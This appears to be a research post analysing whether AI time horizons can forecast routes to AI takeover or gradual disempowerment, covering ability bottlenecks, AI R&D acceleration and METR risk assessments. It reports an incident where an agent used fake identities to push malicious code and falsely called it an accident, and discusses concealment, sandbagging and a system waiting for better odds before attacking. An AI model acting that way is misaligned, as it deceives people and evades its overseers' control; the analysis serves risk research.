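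AI would weaken both kinds of influence if it could do the same work better or more cheaply. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of their income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that didn't insist on close human oversight would outcompete those that did, and could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

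In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer for a long time while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. This assumption matters a lot because the process could take decades, and a war, a financial crisis or a public backlash could interrupt it.

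### Matching the abilities to domains

| Ability | Routes that need it | Domain | Measured horizon | Does human time suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and running experiments | AI research, sabotage | software, machine learning | yes, METR's headline series | yes, where the goal is clear |
| Research taste | AI research | scientific judgment | none | poorly, since a quick choice can matter for months |
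| Hacking | survival outside, seizing power | cyberattack | yes, from Lyptus Research and AISI | yes for set challenges, less so against active defenders |
| Copying itself and surviving | survival outside | system administration, hacking | none | yes for copying, no for surviving |
| Acquiring money and computing power | survival outside, seizing power | business, computer use | none | poorly, since the amount matters and rivals react |
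| Concealment | all except gradual disempowerment | deception | none | no, since it depends on who is watching |
| Strategic planning | seizing power, sabotage | politics, business, war | none | poorly, since time spent doesn't show quality |
| Coordinating many copies | AI research, seizing power | management | none | unclear |
| Persuasion | seizing power, gradual disempowerment | persuasion | none | no, for most purposes |
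| Industrial production | seizing power, gradual disempowerment | robotics, manufacturing | none, apart from a rough figure for making coffee | for single jobs, not for a factory |
| Ordinary office and cultural work | gradual disempowerment | most occupations | none that means much | poorly, since length barely predicts success |

Only programming and hacking have properly measured time horizons. Hacking was a sensible choice to measure, since *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-writers, predicts that it will be among the first AI skills to matter geopolitically. "None" in the table means that nobody has measured a horizon for that task. AI systems may already be good at it, as they are at persuasion.

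A useful time horizon for strategic planning is hard to measure. An evaluator could record how long a consultant takes to write a business plan, but would have to wait years to learn whether the plan was good, and by then competitors would have responded to it.

Money is the natural unit for measuring the ability to acquire resources. For freelance programming jobs, METR similarly preferred to report the share of the available pay that a model earned. But a dollar figure would go out of date, because a trading strategy that makes money for one AI system stops working once many others use it.

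The time horizon for unwritten reasoning measures one ability that would help a model conceal a plan. It doesn't measure the model's ability to detect when people are watching or to make sabotage look like an honest mistake.

The total hours of labour in industrial production don't show how difficult the hardest job is, just as with the thousand one-hour mathematics problems. A car factory uses millions of hours a year, but mostly on short jobs that people do side by side. The total also doesn't show how hard it is to get the whole factory working.

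### Why persuasion doesn't fit on the scale

Persuasion has no time horizon, although researchers have studied it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people, across 707 political issues. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Such studies measure how far people's opinions move.

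The strongest test of AI persuasion against humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in June 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

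In another of the experiments, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

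A time horizon would not capture this advantage, because it does not account for how fast the AI works. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached debater, but at its own speed, its average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments. A debater given an hour instead of 14 minutes might have matched the AI, or the other person might have lost patience. Nobody knows, so we can't say how long a human would take to do what the AI did. Open mathematics problems have no time horizon for the same reason.

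The experiments have no natural threshold for success either. One could count a conversation as a success if it persuades someone who initially disagreed, which happened 48% of the time with AI and 24% to 34% with the different groups of humans. But the conversations were all short, so they give a success rate at roughly one task length, which isn't enough to estimate a time horizon.

Longer experiments might not solve this problem. For example, a chatbot might covertly argue against its users' views on a policy whenever the topic came up for eight weeks, and move their opinions much less than a single openly persuasive conversation would.

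The chatbot would be trying to change somebody's opinion of a policy whether it had a single conversation or eight weeks. Those would be the lengths of two methods, and the task itself has no particular length, so the results wouldn't show that the chatbot could do a short persuasion task but not a long one. The covert chatbot would also have to wait for the topic to come up, and eight weeks of ordinary use might contain very little arguing.

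Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This fading wouldn't hinder a system that needs only one payment, password or signature, but a system trying to steer public opinion for years would have to keep talking to people. That would be easy in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people rely on AI for news, advice and companionship.

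A time horizon might still be measurable for narrow tasks with a clear end, such as getting an employee to reveal a password. Security firms already do this with their clients' permission, and their staff could be timed. The result would depend heavily on which employees were targeted, and it would be weak evidence of whether an AI could win an election.

### One attack that used several abilities

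These abilities combined in an incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI had given AI agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

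In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. The Record reports that it timed the fake endorsements to look independent. When a GitHub user exposed the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed the malicious part was an accident. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

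This attack drew on programming, hacking, research into people, persuasion, concealment and coordination. From this run, a cyber horizon would count only whether the agent solved the challenge. Timing a human on the whole attack wouldn't help much either, because a single figure wouldn't show which part was weakest.

The agent was weakest at fooling people. A maintainer refused the code, a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment, and AISI's security team noticed the agent's traffic through the anonymity network Tor. This is compatible with AI's success against debate champions, because participants in those experiments had agreed to a chat about policy and had little to lose by changing their minds. A maintainer, by contrast, has good reason to distrust strangers and can inspect the code.

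The incident is weak evidence of how often models would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI can't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the challenge had no legitimate solution, although it also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. The incident is better evidence of ability, because the agent put together a campaign of this kind without being told to deceive anyone. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

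### Few abilities at a high level, or many at an ordinary level

A takeover may need only a few abilities, but at a very high level. A system good enough at AI research, or at hacking and concealment, might be able to take over even if it were mediocre at law, nursing and songwriting. It would have to beat organisations trying to stop it, and it might not get many attempts. Carlsmith calls early failures warning shots, because they would alert people to the danger while AI systems were still weak enough to correct. Carlsmith doesn't expect the warnings to be enough by themselves, and thinks there would be fewer of them with more capable systems.

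Gradual disempowerment needs AI to be good enough at most kinds of economic, cultural and political work, and cheap enough for employers to prefer it. The systems don't have to outperform the best people, break into anything or hide anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they don't have to be misaligned in the usual sense either, because aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't prevent disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many AI systems together, with no single defining event.

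For ordinary work, success rates like those Mertens and colleagues prefer to report are more informative than a time horizon. Time horizons also leave out cost, which matters because an AI system that does a job slightly worse than a person at a hundredth of the price may still replace that person.

The gradual route also depends on whether people and institutions hand work over to AI, which no test of an AI system can measure. Their decisions depend on laws, trust and habit as well as price. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up adoption. Even so, adoption could lag years behind ability in medicine or government, while managers elsewhere might automate work that AI does badly. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be a more direct sign of this kind of disempowerment than any time horizon, though it would come late and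 wouldn't measure changes in culture or politics.

Widespread adoption could also make a takeover easier. If AI systems already ran most companies, factories and government offices, a misaligned system might start with much of the money, influence and infrastructure on Carlsmith's list. It would need less skill at hacking or persuasion than a system that had to acquire those resources.

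## Whether one domain decides when the danger begins

AI systems won't acquire all the abilities a takeover might need at the same time, so anyone estimating when the danger begins has to choose which ability to track. One answer is the last ability to arrive among those a given route to takeover requires, since AI systems can't take that route until they have them all. Another is AI research, because ability there could speed up progress in every other domain. A third answer is that no single ability determines the date, because there are several routes and the danger begins as soon as AI systems can take any of them.

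### A simple model

Suppose a domain's horizon is h today and doubles every τ months, and a route needs a horizon of θ in that domain. The horizon then has to double log2(θ/h) times, so the domain is ready after

T = τ × log2(θ/h) months.

A route opens once every domain it requires is ready, so its opening date is the latest T among those domains. The danger begins when the first route opens.

| Domain (illustrative numbers) | Horizon now | Horizon needed | Doubling time | Ready after |
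|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | 160 hours | 4 months | 13 months |
| Computer use | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 4 months | 16 months |
| Physical work | 2 minutes | 8 hours | 20 months | 158 months |

The required horizons are invented, and the other inputs are only loosely based on measured values. The row for physical work is especially speculative because it combines a rough figure for making coffee with the growth rate of Tesla's driving system.

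A route that needs all three domains opens after 158 months, or just over 13 years. Most of that delay comes from the slow doubling time for physical work, not its low starting point. If horizons for physical work doubled every four months, the domain would be ready in 32 months.

### The slowest required domain

The slowest domain on a route's list is its bottleneck domain. The case for watching it depends on two assumptions, that the list is fixed and that strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. If both hold, progress in other domains doesn't make the route open any sooner. Even if software horizons grew a thousandfold overnight, the route in the example would still open after 158 months.

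In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR similarly expected the date and speed of automation, both in AI research and in the whole economy, to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. It therefore wanted to know which skills are hardest for AI and how fast each is improving.

This argument works well for the economy, because full automation means that AI can do every job, including the hardest one. Applied to a takeover, its weak part is the assumption that there is a fixed list of tasks, because a misaligned system can pursue the result it needs by whatever means it is best at.

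Code can sometimes replace work on a screen. Many programs accept instructions from other programs, so a model that writes code well can use them without clicking on anything. If code replaced all the screen work, a route that needed only software and computer use would open after 13 months instead of 16. The route that also needs physical work would still open after 158 months.

People could do the physical work instead of robots, whether the system paid or persuaded them. This substitution matters much more in the example.

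| Change | Date of the route that needs all three domains |
|---|---|
| None | 158 months |
| Code replaces screen work | 158 months |
| People do the physical work | 16 months |
| Code replaces screen work and people do the physical work | 13 months |
| Every doubling time halves today | 79 months |

A defender of the bottleneck argument can reply that hiring people adds requirements. The system has to get money, choose people who will cooperate, give them instructions and check work it can't see directly. Any of these people might go to the police or refuse, as the open-source maintainer did in AISI's July 2026 incident. If AI systems needed 30 months to become good enough at managing human helpers, this route would open after 30 months, not 16.

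The amount of physical work and how long it lasts also matter. Paying a technician for a few days is much easier than keeping power stations and chip factories running for years. An AI system that still depended on people for its electricity would need them to keep working, willingly or out of fear. Robotics therefore seems less important for the start of a takeover than for whether AI systems could later do without humans.

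A weaker form of the bottleneck argument still holds despite these objections. In this form, the date when a route becomes possible depends on the slowest domain that has no good substitute. For physical work, that domain may often be recruiting and managing people, and nobody has measured AI's time horizon for it.

### AI research as a gateway

AI research might be a gateway domain, one in which ability speeds up progress in all the others. It would decide when the danger begins only if AI systems made AI research substantially faster, the faster research improved the other abilities that takeover requires, and the effect was large enough for slow domains to catch up soon.

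Many researchers find this plausible. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other risks. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and recruitment partly targeted researchers who had written about self-improving AI. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at AI companies.

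The model shows how large the effect would have to be. Take software as a stand-in for AI research, and suppose that when it is ready, after 13 months, progress in every domain becomes a times as fast. A domain that would have been ready after T months is then ready after

13 + (T − 13)/a months.

Physical work is ready after 86 months if the speed-up a is 2, after 62 months if a is 3, and after 28 months if a is 10. With a twofold speed-up, most of the wait is still for physical work. The date approaches 13 months only if the speed-up is very large, and AI research then practically decides the date alone.

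### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

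Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

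The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration isn't real.

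The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more believable, because they are hard to reconcile with a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

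In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding that progress sped up is therefore better supported than the finding that AI caused most of the speedup.

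Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in its public August risk report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

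*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, METR thought such a speed-up was probably happening.

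A gateway can therefore open gradually, but in the model it opens all at once after 13 months. Applying METR's twofold speed-up from today would not fix this, because the recent doubling times for software already include some speed-up from AI. Halving them would count some of that speed-up twice.

### How much faster research could become

Even doubling the overall pace takes much more research labour. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the two had contributed equally and growth in computing power stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

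Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so if computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. Research labour would then need to be four to nine times as productive to make progress two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the productivity increase needed today to about tenfold.

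Anthropic staff estimated a gain of about 12 times in their own work in informal Slack polls, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Coding has certainly sped up. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) starts from that figure. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. The gain is much less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job.

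Larger speed-ups are much harder to reach by Cotra's arithmetic. Making overall progress ten times as fast, which in the example would bring physical work forward to 28 months, would require algorithmic progress to be about 15 to 19 times as fast. Research labour would have to be roughly 200 to 360 times as productive, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Huge numbers of fast AI researchers might supply that much labour, but such a gain is far beyond anything METR observed.

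The most serious obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Participants in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues named limited computing power as a constraint, and five named data. If every new idea needs a large experiment, thousands of AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that the acceleration at Anthropic already rules out the strongest version of this objection, because progress doubled when growth in labour sped up but growth in computing power did not. Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms may prove useful only in training runs larger than companies can yet afford.

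Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but more moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that *AI 2027* describes. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. In the example, AI would then be ready for physical work after 62 to 86 months, so only an explosion would bring this date much closer to 13 months.

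Forecasters have moved their dates earlier since the assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. It also covers many sceptics.

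### Whether the speed-up reaches other domains

METR's finding shows that AI is speeding up progress at one company on well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another language model can grade. It doesn't measure whether models are also improving faster at running a business, deceiving a watchful opponent or controlling a robot. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2024, but similarly warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

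Judgment may be a bottleneck even within AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fifteen of the 25 researchers in the interviews distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

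Models don't need excellent judgment to be useful, though. If AI makes experiments easy enough to run, researchers can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. This may be part of what happened at Anthropic. This approach helps less when each experiment takes weeks of computing time, or when nobody can tell quickly whether an idea worked.

Robotics will probably get some of the benefit, since general models have already raised scores on simulated robot tasks. But better algorithms wouldn't remove the need for slow practice in the real world. If faster AI research sped up only the domains where models work on a computer, physical work in the example would still take 158 months.

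AI research is therefore a strong candidate for a domain where progress leads to progress in other computer work, especially work whose results are easy to check. It could plausibly also lead to progress in physical work and in dealing with wary people, but this is still mostly conjecture.

### Several routes to danger

Takeover or disempowerment requires only one open route, so progress in a domain brings the danger closer only if it makes the earliest route open sooner. Suppose sabotage inside an AI company needs only the 160-hour software horizon, seizing power online needs both software and computer use, and a third route also needs physical work. The routes open after 13, 16 and 158 months, respectively. The danger begins after 13 months, even if a breakthrough in robotics cuts the last figure to 30.

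A different threshold can change which domain decides when the danger begins, even if the AI systems stay the same. If successful sabotage needed a software horizon of 640 hours, the sabotage route would open after 21 months. The online route would then open first, at 16 months, so computer use would set the date.

Having several routes also raises the overall risk. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of opening within two years, the chance that at least one opens is 49%. Needing several abilities for one route lowers the risk from that route. If it needs three abilities, each with an independent 70% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all three are ready is 34%. Abilities tend to improve together, which weakens both effects. Even so, someone who considers only the most likely route will tend to underestimate the total risk.

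The main objection is that the routes may share a requirement, since every route except gradual disempowerment needs some concealment. If models were slow to become good at hiding their actions, that could delay every kind of takeover, and one domain would decide when the danger begins.

But the routes need different amounts of concealment. A saboteur inside a company may have to avoid detection for months, whereas a system that has spread to many computers may only need to stay hidden until people can no longer shut it down. Even if concealment were the shared bottleneck, nobody could use this model to estimate when AI would overcome it, because concealment has no time horizon.

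Even when a route is open, an AI system might not attack. A misaligned system might wait if it expected better odds later, and a capable system that is not misaligned would not try at all. The model gives the date when AI systems' lack of ability would no longer protect people, who would then have to rely on the systems' intentions and on human precautions.

No single domain decides when the danger begins in every case. Each route to harm requires AI to be capable in certain domains, and it opens when AI becomes capable enough in the slowest of those that has no substitute. AI's growing ability to do AI research may bring many of these dates forward together. The routes likely to open first depend mainly on software, hacking, AI research and deception, because people or existing institutions can do much of the physical work, so slow progress in robotics is a poor reason to feel safe.

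### Unknown thresholds

The model is better for identifying what matters than for predicting dates, because nobody knows the thresholds, even for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough to automate coding. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

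Each time a domain's threshold doubles, the domain reaches it one doubling time later. If the true threshold were ten times higher, software and computer use would each reach it about 13 months later, and physical work 66 months later. For software and computer use, that delay equals or nearly equals the whole wait in the example. These two domains are three months apart, so an error in only one of their thresholds could easily reverse their order.

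### One attempt or many

A 50% chance of success may be far too low for an act that a system can't retry. A system might wait until it was much more likely to succeed if a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a model's 50% horizon has to be about 30 times the length of a task for the model to succeed 95% of the time. That takes 4.9 more doublings than a 50% chance of success does. In the example, software would reach the required horizon after 33 months instead of 13, and computer use after 36 instead of 16.

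The model is also less likely to succeed when it needs several abilities at once. When the route through software and computer use opens at 16 months, the model has a 50% chance of completing the computer task and about a 60% chance of completing the software task. If failures on the two tasks are independent, it has about a 30% chance of completing both.

Other harmful acts allow many attempts. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into each of 20 similar companies would have a 64% chance of breaking into at least one, again assuming the attempts are independent. If a 5% success rate were enough, the software threshold would be 4.9 doublings lower, and the example's 16-hour horizon would already exceed it. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, because a defence that stops the model at one company will often stop it at others, and early failures could warn the remaining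 companies.

The required reliability can therefore move a date by 20 months in either direction, much more than the three-month gap between software and computer use. The required reliability depends on whether people notice failed attempts and respond to them, which no benchmark measures.

### Changing doubling times

The formula assumes constant doubling times, but in software they have shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest estimate is about 110 days.

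Growth could slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the recent pace partly to companies spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can't keep rising for long, so the analysis predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate showed no sign of the slowdown. If the doubling time returned to seven months, software in the example would be ready after 23 months and computer use after 28.

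Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would then reach the threshold in software after 12 months and in physical work after 113. The doubling times for software (4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on) add up to only 40 months, so the software horizon would pass every finite threshold within that time, and the exact threshold would matter much less. No real horizon can grow without limit, but the example shows why forecasters who agree about today's horizon can disagree by years about when it will reach a given threshold.

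## Whether a single headline horizon misstates the risk

Nobody knows at what time horizon AI systems would become dangerous, so evaluators have mostly used the headline horizon to argue that current systems are well short of that point. This argument is conservative if the headline horizon overstates what AI systems can do, but much less so if it understates their abilities.

### From a time horizon to a judgment of low risk

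METR argued this way about two OpenAI models in 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5, meaning an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, was very unlikely to bring catastrophic risk. METR later noted that defining future models by their capability risks making the argument circular, so the November report instead covers a fixed period, the following six months.

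In that report, METR considers two abilities it regards as precursors to a takeover. One is making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. The other is rogue replication, which means getting and keeping the resources to run independently of people. METR thinks takeover risk is probably low overall if AI systems can do neither.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To estimate how far OpenAI's models might get by April 2026, METR resampled its data many times and projected each sample's horizon forward at that sample's growth rate. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than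 20 hours, so it asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon could do either of the two things.

METR thought this unlikely. If checking AI-written code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, a programmer who checks everything can't become ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at more than a fifth of day-long tasks. An AI running independently would need to be even more reliable, because it would have to evade fraud investigators and the police.

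METR also expected models to do worse in real life than on its tasks. AI agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when horizons were already about an hour, METR had found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity gain.

METR considered a horizon of 20 hours safe, but it did not expect danger to begin at that level. The newest models can reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours, a working week. METR's change of task suite in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a similar adjustment would raise the 20 hours to 31, which is still below 40. So this argument no longer gives any reassurance about the best models, but that doesn't mean they can do either of the two things.

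The argument rested on more than the horizon. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not verify this independently. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that it was probably not underperforming on purpose.

The November conclusion was also narrower than "low risk" suggests. METR did not assess the model's alignment or persuasive ability, the risk of people misusing it, or most kinds of sabotage inside AI companies. METR acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either precursor.

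In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of what the models could not yet do rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine three other things. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress signs of worse misalignment. It would assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. A time horizon is relevant to all three questions but isn't enough to answer any of them.

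### The case for one number

A single headline horizon would be enough if ability in every domain rose together. In the simplest statistical model, each AI system has one general ability, called a common factor, and each benchmark has its own difficulty. A system's score depends on the difference between the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this idea. If this idea held exactly, anyone who knew a system's headline horizon could work out its horizons in other domains.

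Similar growth rates across domains give the idea some support. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons grew at similar rates in software, mathematics, science questions and computer use. Cyber and software horizons also grew at nearly the same rate until early 2026. Within METR's suite, Nguyen and Fithian place 26 AI systems on one scale of ability, and a system's position on that scale predicts how it does on task families left out of the fit. But those tasks nearly all draw on programming, so they can't show whether the same ability matters for persuasion or robotics.

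Scores that rise together over time are weaker evidence of a common factor than they seem. Suppose models' scores on two benchmarks both rise by ten points a year, and each score also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of three points. Over four years of releases, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.94. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero, because a model that did better than the others on one benchmark would be no more likely to do better on the other.

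If software and another domain have shared a trend for several years, we can roughly forecast when the best models will reach a given level in the other domain. But we can judge a particular new model from its headline horizon only if, among models of the same age, those that do better in software also do better elsewhere. Such consistency is missing even within robotics, where many models that lead on one benchmark do badly on another.

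The ratios between domains also change over time. By the rough estimates given earlier, the software horizon was about 60 times the computer-use horizon in 2025 and between 15 and 37 times in 2026. Someone who used the 2025 ratio to estimate the computer-use horizon from the newer headline figure would have underestimated it by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability, including time horizons, has units of a constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Nobody can therefore say exactly how big an improvement a new model is. On METR's scale, for example, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. But the objection applies to domain horizons too. A risk assessment can partly avoid it by asking whether a model is above or below a given level, which requires only that the scale puts models in the right order. Extrapolation requires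 more, because a horizon can grow quickly through a stretch where difficulty hardly rises and then slow down.

The practical case for one number is stronger than the statistical one. A single series takes less work to maintain and is easy to explain, and forecasters need a long run of comparable data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the graph is also easy to share, and Transformer reports that many people who post it imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. A suite of mostly programming tasks can't show that.

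### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best evidence that the headline horizon overstates ability comes from AI companies' own work. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

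| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates improved quickly, but they are low for models that can reportedly do a week's work. One can estimate rough horizons from them by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and drawing METR's curve through the two points. In October the log-odds of success fell by 0.46 from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, so β is about 0.46 and the curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes. A 40-hour horizon would be 18 times as long.

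The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes for March. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter. Both 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Even so, people can look at the same success rates and disagree about whether progress is fast, depending on which horizon they use.

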